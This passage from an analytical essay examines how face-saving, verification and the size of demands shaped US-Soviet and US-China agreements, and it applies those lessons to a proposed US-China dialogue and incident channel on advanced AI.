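|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warning line | Bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | Bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

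The passages otherwise match almost word for word, though each government names its own country first. Negotiators probably agreed on one text and let each side choose its own noun.

The White House still tried to claim a small victory. *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026) reports that Trump wrote on social media that Xi "seemed to like" the new name for artificial intelligence. When reporters asked about the term, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that China respected the American choice and that the parties could talk further "to seek consensus", according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). The answer implied that the two sides had not yet agreed, which contradicted the White House's claim that both had adopted the term, but it was polite enough that Trump did not have to respond.

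A government can also place a sensitive subject inside larger talks, as with the AI exchange at the New York trade talks on 20 September. Despite its headline, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) is mostly about trade and covers AI in one sentence at the end. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that four days later, the Commerce Ministry listed the exchange after tariff cuts, two new councils for trade and investment, and an extension of the trade truce. Readers are unlikely to see one line about AI in a long list as a surrender, and officials can point to gains elsewhere on it.

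The ministry called this the "first dialogue on AI", but it was the first only within the trade talks. The two governments had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI alone. Each issued its own account afterwards, and Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* found no major agreement in either. The trade setting may have helped in 2026, but the comparison is weak because the US had a new president and AI had become much more capable. The setting may not have been a deliberate choice, since Bessent already led the trade talks.

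Secrecy does the most to reduce the loss of face, and the best-known case again comes from the Cuban missile crisis. On 27 October 1962, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev demanded that the United States remove its Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey in exchange for the Soviet missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy replied in writing with only a pledge not to invade Cuba. That evening he sent his brother Robert, the attorney general, to assure the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, orally that the Jupiters would go too. Dobrynin's cable to Moscow, which the National Security Archive has published in translation, quotes Robert Kennedy as saying that the president's "greatest difficulty" was public discussion of Turkey. Robert Kennedy asked for four or five months to remove the missiles and said that only two or three other people in Washington knew.

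The missiles had little military value, and Khrushchev later called the pledge symbolic because they were obsolete. An open trade would have scored 2 for authorship, since the demand came from Moscow, and 2 for publicity. The secret version scored 0 for publicity, and authorship hardly mattered because the public thought Kennedy had made the decision alone. Face was not the only concern, since Robert Kennedy also warned that an open withdrawal would tear apart NATO, to which Turkey belonged.

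The Kennedys worked hard to keep the secret. When Khrushchev confirmed the arrangement in a private letter, Robert Kennedy handed it back and told Dobrynin that such a document could do "irreparable harm" to his political career, according to the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022). Documents from the National Security Archive show that as the Jupiters came down, the State Department told American embassies to discourage comparisons with Cuba and to give photographers no official help. But it advised against stopping people from photographing the trucks, because too much mystery would attract attention.

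Parallel unilateral statements are a less extreme option, in which each government announces what it intends to do and neither signs a joint text that its critics could pick apart. After the Beijing summit in May 2026, for instance, China called Taiwan the most important issue in the relationship in its account, while the White House left Taiwan out of its own, as Fox News reported. The two governments could likewise announce the same AI precaution on the same day, each as its own policy. Neither would then be obeying the other, though they also wouldn't have promised each other anything.

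With multilateral cover, a third party makes the proposal, so both rivals can accept it without accepting each other's terms. Kennedy had a reserve plan of this kind. If Khrushchev had rejected the secret offer, Andrew Cordier, a former UN official, would have asked the UN secretary-general to propose the missile trade publicly. Kennedy could then have agreed to a UN appeal rather than a Soviet demand. The plan became unnecessary when Khrushchev accepted the offer on 28 October, according to an account from the National Security Archive.

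A UN label could make an AI measure easier for China to accept but harder for the United States. Beijing would welcome the label. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said in October 2026 that the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). The Trump administration would lose more face by accepting a measure with that label. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, wrote after the summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

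### Promises made before the talks

Before the next exchange took place, Kratsios had already told the public what the United States would not accept. Public promises like this can help a negotiator, because an opponent who knows that a government would suffer at home for breaking its word may offer that government better terms, but they cause problems when both sides make them.

Suppose that two governments are dividing ten points of advantage, and that each gets 3 points if the talks fail. Each will accept any division that gives it at least 3, so many divisions are possible, and they might settle on 5 each. Then one government promises its public at least 7 points and would lose 5 points for breaking the promise. It can no longer accept 6, because that would leave it with 6 − 5 = 1, less than the 3 it gets if the talks fail. The other government will still accept 3, so the first can now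 get 7 instead of 5. But if the other government makes the same promise, no division can give both of them 7, so the talks fail and each gets 3 instead of 5.

The political scientists Bahar Leventoğlu and Ahmer Tarar analysed this trap in 2005 and found that a public commitment gives a negotiator leverage if breaking it would hurt the negotiator at home. When both negotiators would be hurt about equally, however, both make demands that no deal could satisfy, and both would do better if neither had made a public commitment. Their later paper, *Public commitment in crisis bargaining*, applies the idea to crises that could lead to war. Unlike Fearon's leaders, the two sides in its model have no private information, but they may still go to war if both use public commitments to gain leverage.

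In the acceptance rule, a public vow mainly increases h, because it adds an audience cost. In the earlier example, if 20 percent of the audience saw acceptance as yielding, a vow that raised h from 5 to 12 would increase the face cost from 1 to 2.4. The result would fall from +1 to −0.4, and the government would refuse.

Before the Buenos Aires dinner, the Chinese government had used strong public language that made it harder to concede. In July 2018 a Foreign Ministry spokesperson compared Americans who supported the tariffs to Don Quixote, and state media published months of tough commentary. The Beijing analyst Wu Qiang said that it was hard to turn around after that, although Chinese negotiators were by then looking for a truce. China still agreed to one. On AI, China and the United States have taken conflicting public positions on the role of the United Nations. Neither seems to have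 publicly ruled out warning the other about an AI accident, which leaves more room for agreement on incident reporting.

### Disputes over unclear terms

If an agreement is secret or vaguely worded, the parties may later disagree about what they promised. After the Buenos Aires dinner, the White House said that China would buy a "very substantial amount" of American products, a promise too vague to check. The Dow Jones index fell 3.1 percent while investors tried to work out what the two sides had settled, although share prices fall for many reasons. The draft trade agreement that followed collapsed in May 2019.

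The Jupiter arrangement produced a much longer dispute. Dean Rusk and McGeorge Bundy, two of Kennedy's closest advisers, maintained for decades that the president had told the Soviets about his plans rather than offered a trade. Robert Kennedy wrote explicitly in his diary that the Jupiters were part of the deal, but Theodore Sorensen, who edited the diary for publication in 1969, removed those passages and admitted this only in 1989. The disagreement did little practical harm because the promise was simple and the United States kept it within months. The missiles had left Turkey by April 1963, and the Soviets could see that they were gone. A secret promise to do something every year, or to do something the other side cannot observe, would be far easier to break and deny.

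Kennedy's secrecy also shifted much of the loss of face from Washington to Moscow. The public story was that Khrushchev had "blinked" when Kennedy threatened to invade Cuba. Khrushchev could not correct it without ending the arrangement, because the Americans had warned that any Soviet mention of their assurance would cancel it. A government that accepts a hidden concession from its rival should therefore consider how its own side of the bargain will look to people who don't know about the concession.

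A secret concession can also leak, and it may then look worse than one the government had announced. In the same example, suppose that only 5 percent of the audience sees yielding while the secret holds, so the loss of face is 0.25. If the secret leaks, 90 percent sees yielding and h rises from 5 to 6 because the government also looks dishonest, so the loss is 5.4. On average, accepting is worthwhile only if the chance of a leak is below about one in three. Kennedy could rely on nine men who had been in the same room, but a safety measure that company engineers have to carry out would be much harder to hide.

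The objection is strongest where the unclear words describe what someone must do. The two names for the AI dialogue don't cause this problem, because everyone knows which meetings they refer to, but the word "incident" does. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which events would justify using the new channel and what each side would have to tell the other. According to Stan, the Americans had proposed an alert system before the summit for incidents that threaten national security, but the White House summary does not define the term. If a Chinese model caused damage abroad and Beijing gave no warning, Washington might accuse it of breaking the agreement, while Beijing could reply that the event did not count. Officials could prevent this by privately agreeing on a precise definition and letting each government describe the channel to its public as it likes.

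## Why small, checkable arms agreements last, and when they do not

A clear definition of an incident helps only if each government can tell whether the other is keeping its promise. People who design agreements between enemies therefore often advise starting with small measures that are easy to check. Their argument runs like this:

1. A small measure costs little face, so a rival can accept it.
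2. Each side checks that the other complies, and the good results build trust.
3. Trust makes larger measures possible.
4. Small, checkable agreements therefore last, and larger ones grow out of them.

The best evidence comes from arms control, because the United States and the Soviet Union made agreements of every size while preparing for war against each other. This evidence supports the claim about saving face better than the claims about trust.

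### The hotline and the Incidents at Sea agreement

During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev sometimes waited many hours for each other's messages to be delivered, decoded and translated. In June 1963 their governments agreed to install a direct line, which opened that August. The hotline used teleprinters, not telephones, and its terms treated the two sides as equals. Each government wrote in its own language and gave the other machines to print it. Both encrypted their messages with random keys used only once, so neither had to reveal its secret coding methods. Operators sent test messages every hour, which made any fault obvious.

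Premier Alexei Kosygin used the hotline on the first day of the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, and he and President Lyndon Johnson exchanged about 20 messages within a week. The two governments have replaced the equipment several times since then and kept the hotline. But it doesn't require either government to give up a weapon or change a plan, so its survival is weak evidence about whether agreements with those requirements last.

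The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 asked for more. In the 1960s American and Soviet ships bumped each other on purpose and aimed their weapons in mock attacks, while aircraft flew low over ships to intimidate the crews. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea while making passes at an American aircraft carrier, and its whole crew died. The United States had proposed talks that March, but the Soviet Union did not accept until November 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the agreement at the Moscow summit in May 1972. Its main terms were:

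- Ships keep far enough apart to avoid collisions, even when one is spying on the other.
- Crews do not stage mock attacks, launch objects towards the other side's ships or shine lights at their bridges.
- Pilots do not perform stunts over ships or drop dangerous objects near them.
- Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of anything that could endanger ships or aircraft.
- The navies exchange information about incidents through their attachés in the two capitals, and delegations meet every year to review how the agreement is working.

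Rules such as a ban on mock attacks against ships need no inspectors. The crew of the targeted ship knows at once that the other side has broken the rule, and detecting the violation reveals nothing else that the crew could not already see.

Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, reports that incidents between the American and Soviet navies fell from 100 to 40 a year within two years of their 1972 agreement. Relations between the two governments were also improving in 1972, which may explain part of the drop. But when nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean during the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, they had no serious incidents. The agreement reduced the danger but did not end it. The historian David Winkler lists more than 300 reportable incidents between the US Navy and the Soviet, Russian or Chinese navies since 1972, according to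 a review of his book, the Naval Historical Foundation's *Incidents at Sea*.

The annual reviews built trust, though not always by checking. Vice Admiral John Weinel, who led the American delegation at the first review in 1973, told his team not to posture or look down on the Russians. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) recounts that an airline had lost the Soviet delegation's luggage. When Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev demanded to know where it was, Weinel replied, for reasons he never understood, that the Americans had not finished searching it. Alekseyev spent the rest of the visit telling people how honest Weinel was.

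The reviews also continued through crises that ended other contacts. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy accused Soviet ships and aircraft of repeatedly breaking the rules around the USS Harlan County, which was observing an exercise in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the review due in Moscow that May. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler 2022) describes how a Pentagon legal adviser argued against postponement, because the Soviets could then say that the Americans had broken the agreement, and because the review was the proper place to complain about violations. The delegation went to Moscow but refused the more lavish entertainment, and its hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

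The agreement faced a harder test in September 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner and Soviet ships harassed the American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreckage. The Americans protested through the agreed channel, and the harassment stopped. At the 1984 review, the Soviet officers were eager to repair the damage.

One reason for this eagerness was prestige. Captain Edward Melanson, a member of the American delegation, observed that the Soviet Navy valued the agreement because dealing directly with the US Navy set it apart from the other Soviet services. The officers who ran the agreement would therefore have lost prestige if it had collapsed. The Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018) attributes part of the agreement's success to its management by naval officers instead of career diplomats. American and Russian delegations still held the annual review in July 2019,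 according to the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2019 Statement* (2019), five years after Russia had seized Crimea.

### The maritime talks between the United States and China

In January 1998 the United States and China signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which set up regular talks about safety at sea but no rules for ships. Pedrozo, who had worked at the Pentagon during the negotiations, argued in 2012 against giving China an agreement like the Soviet one. He wrote that it would suggest the Chinese navy was on a par with the American navy, and that the prestige might win the Chinese navy a larger share of its country's defence budget. Here the stronger side stood to lose face, because it would have had to treat a weaker navy as an equal. Even so, in 2014 the two defence ministries agreed on rules of behaviour for encounters at sea.

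The talks have been much less steady than the Soviet reviews. Officials used them in 2001 to discuss the collision between the American surveillance plane and the Chinese fighter, but in December 2020 the Chinese side did not appear at a three-day online session. In U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *PLA a ‘No-Show’ for Operational Maritime and Aviation Safety Dialogue* (2020), Admiral Phil Davidson called this another example of China failing to honour its agreements. According to China Daily (2020), a Chinese navy spokesman said that the Americans had not kept to what the two sides had agreed about the meeting and were entirely to blame.

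The two militaries met again a year later, but in August 2022 Beijing cancelled the talks to protest US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. They resumed in Honolulu in April 2024, the first session since December 2021, according to VOV World's *US, China resume negotiations on operational safety*. Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2026) reports that the most recent session was in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, and that the delegations agreed on an agenda for 2027.

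In *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022), China listed the maritime talks third among its responses to Pelosi's visit, after two other sets of military talks, although the visit had nothing to do with safety at sea. A government that wants to show anger needs something visible to give up, and meetings that are easy to hold are also easy to cancel. An easy exit reduces the loss of face a government risks by joining an agreement, but it can also make the agreement a convenient target. The maritime agreement has been in force for 28 years, but the two sides have repeatedly stopped using it, so whether the talks have lasted depends on what "lasted" means.

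The United States and China also disagree about what the talks are for. Washington and Moscow both wanted their warships to move freely around the world, so they could discuss how crews should behave when they met. China objects to American surveillance within 200 nautical miles of its coast, however safely the crews behave. When the talks resumed in December 2021, the Chinese side urged the Americans to stop sending ships and aircraft to the South China Sea, according to the South China Morning Post. Pedrozo also noted that most of the harassment between 2005 and 2009 came from Chinese civilian agencies. A navy-to-navy agreement would not have bound those agencies, so the harassment could have continued without China breaking any of the terms.

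### Whether small concessions build trust

In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for enemies to start reducing tension when neither trusts the other enough to sign anything. He called it "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction", or GRIT. One government announces a small concession and carries it out on schedule, whether or not its rival has promised anything. It invites the rival to choose a concession to make in return. Each step must be easy to check and leave the government able to defend itself. If the rival reciprocates, the next step can be larger, but if it takes advantage, the government answers firmly and takes no further risk. GRIT suits a rival that fears looking weak, because the rival never has to obey a demand.

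Kennedy tried something similar on 10 June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries also refrained. Soviet newspapers printed his speech, and Khrushchev welcomed it and said he was halting production of strategic bombers. The hotline agreement came ten days after the speech. In August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, who studied these months as "the Kennedy experiment", thought they supported the idea that small gestures can reduce hostility.

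The experiment had no control group, and both leaders had other reasons to compromise after the missile crisis. Their governments had been negotiating a test ban since 1958. They had also tried a mutual pause in testing from 1958 to 1961, which was small and easy to check, but it ended when the Soviet Union resumed testing.

Kennedy's gesture also required little sacrifice, because the United States had completed a large series of atmospheric tests in November 1962 and had little need for another so soon. The political scientist Andrew Kydd showed in 2000 why such a gesture can fail to reassure a rival. In his model, each government is unsure whether the other wants to cooperate or to exploit it. A concession reassures only if a government planning to cheat would not have made it.

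For example, suppose an honest rival would gain 6 points from lasting cooperation, while a rival that plans to cheat would gain only 3 in the short period before anyone noticed. Both would make a concession that lost them 1 point, so it would reveal nothing about their intentions. Neither would make one that lost them 7 points. Only the honest rival would make a concession that lost it 4 points, so that concession would distinguish the two. The loss can include the risk that the other side will take advantage.

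Kydd applied the model to the end of the Cold War. In August 1985 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped nuclear tests and invited the United States to join him. The Reagan administration refused, partly because it thought the Soviets had just finished the tests they needed, and Gorbachev ended the halt in early 1987. Western governments changed their minds about him after he made concessions that a deceiver would have avoided, such as withdrawing from Afghanistan and giving up control of Eastern Europe.

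An AI safety request is easier to accept if it requires little sacrifice, but a measure that requires a rival to give up nothing will not reassure anybody. A government can, however, give up something valuable on terms that let it save face, and the other side will still learn from the sacrifice.

### When inspection reveals too much

Verification can reassure even a government that has learned nothing about its rival's intentions, but inspectors may see more than they came to check. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is the main obstacle to arms control. A deal must be transparent enough to expose cheating without revealing so many other secrets that the inspecting side could gain a military advantage.

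Their model has one state that could arm in secret and another that wants to prevent it. Leaving out a small discount for delay, the first state will keep its promise if

(λ + τ × (1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × g − k

The left side is the expected loss from cheating. S is the largest reward the other state can offer for compliance and take away as punishment. λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, at which point everyone sees the new weapon. τ is the chance that the other state detects a programme that has not yet succeeded. On the right side, g is the gain from having the weapon and k is the cost of trying to build it.

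If λ is 0.1, S is 10, g is 50 and k is 1, the expected loss from cheating is 1 + 9τ and the expected gain is 4, so the chance of detection, τ, must be at least one in three to deter cheating. The states need inspectors only to make up any shortfall left by satellites and spies. But if any chance of detection above one in five would require revealing so much that the inspecting state would rather attack than keep the deal, no level of inspection satisfies both sides, and they go on arming although both would prefer a deal.

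The formula also gives a reason, unrelated to trust, for starting small. If the forbidden weapon were worth 20 points instead of 50, the expected gain from cheating would fall to 1 and the deal would need no monitoring. Coe and Vaynman similarly argue that a limit of 100 nuclear warheads needs less monitoring than a total ban, because a few hidden warheads would matter much less under the limit.

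The paper's historical cases fit the model. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspectors even though it had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996. The office that concealed those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had placed agents in the inspection teams while supporting attempts to overthrow him. American officials took Iraq's resistance as evidence that it was hiding weapons. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and were hard to hide, but not armies or air forces. Britain refused the inspections that a broader deal would have needed because they would have shown how unprepared it was.

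The same problem shaped the test ban of 1963. Each side could detect explosions in the atmosphere from outside the other's territory, but the Americans wanted inspections to distinguish underground tests from earthquakes. Khrushchev feared espionage and offered no more than three a year, while Kennedy's negotiators wanted seven. The treaty did not ban underground tests, and the United States conducted more nuclear tests after signing it than before.

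Agreements are correspondingly rare. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 since 1713, fewer than one a year and only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. The arms races in Coe and Vaynman's three sets of cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. They therefore tested their theory on some of the largest arms races in history, although this does not mean that fear of inspection caused all that spending.

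An AI developer's computers hold trade secrets, and perhaps military ones, alongside whatever an inspector would want to see. A rival's refusal to admit inspectors is therefore poor evidence that it is hiding something dangerous.

### Two large agreements

The hotline and the test ban did not lead fairly soon to limits on nuclear missiles, as we would expect if trust grew from small agreements. Proposals to freeze missile numbers failed in 1964, the Soviet Union had built more than a thousand long-range missiles by 1970, and the superpowers did not agree on limits until 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to spy satellites, which allowed each side to count the other's missile silos without asking permission.

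The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is the clearest example of an ambitious arms agreement that lasted. It was in force from 1988 to 2019 and banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet. For 13 years, inspectors from each side visited the other's bases and watched the gates of a missile factory.

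The first negotiations, between 1980 and 1983, failed over inspections. The United States proposed visits to almost any missile site at any time, but its officials later concluded that they could not accept this at home because Soviet inspectors would see radar and stealth technology. In the second round, the Americans proposed inspecting only one production plant and devised a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. Coe and Vaynman write that Soviet political leaders decided inspections might embarrass the military but would hardly affect the balance of power, so they were willing to accept the embarrassment.

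The terms also protected Soviet standing. Moscow gave up more than twice as many missiles as Washington, the kind of sacrifice Kydd's model requires, but both countries had to meet the same limit of zero. The Soviets had rejected this outcome when Reagan proposed it in 1981, but by 1987 Gorbachev had made sweeping disarmament proposals of his own, so he could present the result as partly his.

In September 1987, three months before the INF Treaty was signed, Reagan's advisers were still arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. Vaynman believes such doubts probably helped. On this view, a larger agreement requires uncertainty about the rival's intentions and a way to check its compliance, but not trust. A government that is 90 percent sure its rival will cheat has no reason to negotiate. If political upheaval in the rival country lowers that to 50 percent, a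 deal with strong monitoring becomes worth trying.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended after the United States accused Russia of testing and deploying a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. Inspections had stopped in 2001, as the treaty provided, and the United States made its accusation public in 2014. The timing suggests that inspections had discouraged cheating, but Russian leaders had also come to resent a ban that did not apply to China and other neighbours.

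The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991 were also large, but they had little verification. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground forces' short-range nuclear weapons, about 2,150 warheads, and remove such weapons from surface ships and attack submarines. He called on the Soviet Union to do the same. Gorbachev announced matching measures eight days later, and President Boris Yeltsin extended them for Russia in January 1992. Neither side signed a treaty or admitted inspectors to confirm the cuts.

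These parallel unilateral statements resembled Osgood's method with a very large first step. Both governments had an unusual reason to comply, because the Soviet Union was falling apart and warheads scattered among its republics endangered Moscow as well as Washington. When those conditions passed, the lack of checking mattered more. American officials have accused Russia of keeping some of the warheads it promised to eliminate, and neither government can prove its case. In 2023 Congress ordered a new nuclear cruise missile for submarines, the kind of weapon Bush had taken off them.

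The six tests can show whether agreements lasted better when accepting them meant little loss of face. The scores below are for the side that accepted an American proposal, which was Beijing in the maritime talks and Moscow in the other cases.

| Agreement | Rank | Authorship | Symmetry | Publicity | Reversibility | Exposure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
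| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Nuclear initiatives, 1991 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Maritime talks, 1998 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The INF Treaty had by far the highest score and worked for decades, while the maritime talks had one of the lowest and repeatedly stopped. Five agreements are too few to be conclusive, and governments accepted all five. But all five score 0 for rank, which suggests that face has more to do with whether a government accepts an agreement than with how long it lasts.

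### Agreements that survive because they ask for little

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that governments mostly sign treaties requiring them to do what they would have done anyway. They were replying to scholars who had noticed that governments keep most of their treaties without much threat of punishment, and had concluded that enforcement was rarely necessary. Downs and his colleagues measured the depth of an agreement by how far it makes a government depart from what it would otherwise have done. A shallow agreement survives because nobody gains by breaking it, while deeper agreements tempt governments to cheat and so need stronger enforcement.

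This considerably weakens the case for small agreements. The hotline and the maritime talks are shallow by this measure. The test ban was deeper, but it left both countries free to develop new warheads through underground tests. The Incidents at Sea agreement is a stronger example, because the two navies had been harassing each other for years and did it much less afterwards.

Governments may also keep an agreement alive by ignoring violations. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that Washington typically hesitates to act on an opponent's cheating because it wants to protect the arms control process. The American response to the INF violation partly fits this pattern, since the United States stayed in the treaty for five years after its public accusation. But it eventually left, and in 1980 the US Navy used the Incidents at Sea review to complain about violations. The fact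 that an agreement has lasted is therefore good evidence of success only when someone has been checking for violations and complaining about them.

Some governments build weak agreements on purpose. *Deflective Cooperation* (Mantilla, 2023) uses archives in several countries to reconstruct the negotiations behind the 1980 UN convention on certain conventional weapons. From the late 1960s, a coalition including Sweden, Mexico and Yugoslavia campaigned to ban some of these weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union opposed the bans but did not want to be seen blocking a popular cause. They joined the talks and worked for more than ten years to weaken the result, for instance by slowing debates and manipulating procedures. The convention restricts the use of landmines and incendiary weapons but has no provisions for verification or enforcement. It has been in force since 1983, but most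 observers think it failed to curb the use of these weapons.

Mantilla calls such arrangements face-saving institutions. In his view they are more than empty gestures, because they help governments manage a disagreement they cannot resolve. His theory rests on one detailed case. Still, a government that would be embarrassed to reject AI safety outright might likewise agree to a measure and then remove whatever would make it work. Vague duties with no means of checking them would be a warning sign.

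A small measure is easier for a rival to accept if it treats the rival as an equal. It tends to last if each side can see violations for itself and neither would gain much from them. It is even more likely to last when the people who run it would lose something if it ended, as the Soviet naval officers would have. A government that wants reassurance about its rival's intentions has to ask for a bigger sacrifice. If it can find a way to check compliance without exposing other secrets, it can ask before the two sides trust each other.

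## Why large demands can push a rival to build its own technology

If a country asks a rival for a bigger sacrifice, the rival may refuse, and it may also decide that it depends too much on that country. Critics of American technology policy often say that Washington asked too much of China, and that Beijing responded with a self-reliance drive, a state programme to replace foreign technology with domestic technology.

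This account combines two things that governments do. They demand that a rival change its conduct, for instance by rewriting a law, and they deny it things it needs, such as chips. Governments often threaten a denial to enforce a demand, but the two give a rival different reasons to build its own technology. A denial leaves customers without a supplier, so any domestic firm that can make a substitute has buyers waiting, whereas a demand alone doesn't interrupt supplies. AI safety requests are demands, but most of the evidence on self-reliance concerns denials.

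### Why rivals concede less than allies

*The Sanctions Paradox* (Drezner, 1999) gives the best-known explanation of why demands on rivals achieve so little. It covers economic coercion, in which one state threatens to disrupt trade or aid unless another meets a political demand. It begins with two cases from the early 1990s. UN sanctions cost Iraq about half of its pre-war national product, and all its major trading partners took part, but Iraq refused to give up any of Kuwait. The United States, acting alone, used a milder measure against Israel, an ally, withholding $10 billion in loan guarantees until it stopped building settlements in the occupied territories. Prime Minister Yitzhak Shamir's government refused, which helped bring about his defeat in the June 1992 election, and the next government agreed to freeze new settlements.

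Drezner explains the difference by what each side expects to happen later:

1. A state that refuses a demand loses trade or aid.
2. A state that concedes gives up whatever the other side wanted. It also enters the next dispute in a weaker position, because the other side has gained resources and now expects it to yield.
3. The more disputes a state expects, the more this weakness matters.
4. Adversaries expect many disputes, so they concede least, even though governments are most eager to threaten them.

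Suppose a government would lose 5 points of trade to sanctions if it refused a demand. If it conceded, it would give up 2 points and lose another point in every later dispute with the same country because it had conceded. A government that expects one more dispute would lose 3 points in total by conceding, so it gives in, but one that expects six would lose 8 and prefers the sanctions.

Drezner's predictions also depend on how much more the target would suffer than the state making the threat:

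| | Few future conflicts expected | Many future conflicts expected |
|---|---|---|
| Target would suffer much more | Significant concessions | Moderate concessions |
| Target would suffer only slightly more | Nobody attempts coercion | Minor concessions |

*Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* (Drezner, 1998) tests these ideas statistically and finds strong support for them. Drezner's later article, *How not to sanction*, compares the sanctions on Iraq with those that Trump reimposed on Iran in 2018, and reports that both targets suffered crippling costs and made no observable concessions. But governments may also ask more of their enemies than of their friends, which would produce fewer concessions even if nobody thought about the future. According to the table, a rival that is much more vulnerable than the state threatening it should still concede something.

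The second step of the argument matters most for AI safety. Beijing can answer a warning about an AI accident without giving Washington anything it could use in next year's trade talks. Revealing where its data centres are vulnerable would weaken Beijing's bargaining position and its reputation for resolve, and polite wording alone would not prevent that.

### Demands on Japan and China

Japan gave way to a large American demand in 1986, as Drezner's model predicts for an ally. American chip makers complained that Japanese companies were selling memory chips abroad below cost while Japanese customers bought few foreign chips. In the Semiconductor Agreement that September, the Japanese government agreed to stop the underpriced sales. In a secret side letter, it also recognised the American industry's expectation that foreign firms, which then held under 10 percent of the Japanese market, would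 win slightly more than 20 percent within five years.

The two governments soon disagreed about whether the letter contained a promise. In April 1987 President Reagan imposed tariffs of 100 percent on about $300 million worth of Japanese goods, including computers and television sets. A second agreement in 1991 put the 20 percent figure in the public text, and foreign firms reached it at the end of 1992.

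Japan already led the world in memory chips, so it did not need a self-reliance drive. But the episode made the next American demand harder to accept. In 1989 the politician Shintaro Ishihara and Sony's chairman, Akio Morita, published *The Japan That Can Say No*, which became a bestseller. At a summit with President Bill Clinton in February 1994, Prime Minister Morihiro Hosokawa refused numerical targets for other imports, and the talks failed. Japanese officials had seen the United States turn a hope into a numerical target and then use that target to justify tariffs. The loss in later disputes that Drezner describes occurred here even between allies.

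American demands on China during the 2018-2019 trade war went further, because they concerned how China runs its economy. In May 2018 American negotiators asked Beijing to end subsidies for the industries in Made in China 2025, a state plan for leading in ten advanced sectors. Chinese officials reportedly told state media to mention the plan less often, and Premier Li Keqiang left it out of his annual report in March 2019. The government dropped the name, which had annoyed Washington, but continued to support the industries.

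By the spring of 2019 the negotiators had a draft agreement of nearly 150 pages. The Americans wanted China to commit in it to changing specific laws, such as those on trade secrets and pressure to hand over technology. On 3 May, according to Reuters, Beijing sent the draft back with those commitments deleted from all seven chapters. Trump announced higher tariffs two days later, and on 10 May the rate on $200 billion of Chinese goods rose from 10 to 25 percent. Liu He, China's chief negotiator, told Chinese reporters that every country has its dignity and that the text had to be balanced.

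The draft would have scored 2 for authorship and 2 for symmetry, since the Americans had written the demands and were not offering to rewrite their own laws. In March 2019, while the talks continued, China's legislature passed on its own initiative a foreign investment law that forbids officials to force companies to transfer technology. This suggests that the form of the demand mattered. But Beijing also had material reasons to refuse, because Washington meant to keep some tariffs and decide when to restore others. A promise in a treaty is also easier to enforce than a domestic law, which may be why the Americans wanted one and the Chinese did not.

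Within a week of the tariff increase, the US Commerce Department put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei on its Entity List, which bars American firms from selling to companies on it without a licence. This large cutoff came soon after a failed demand, so it is hard to tell which did more to alarm Beijing.

In January 2020 the two governments signed a smaller deal, Phase One, which left out the hardest questions, such as state subsidies. China promised to buy at least $200 billion more American goods and services over two years than it would have bought at the 2017 rate. The economist Chad Bown calculated that this required purchases of $502.4 billion in the covered categories. China bought $288.8 billion, or 57 percent of that, and so none of the extra $200 billion. The pandemic and the grounding of Boeing's 737 MAX explain part of the shortfall, but the targets were unrealistic from the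 start. Anyone could follow the shortfall in monthly trade statistics, so a measure that is easy to check can still fail if it asks for too much.

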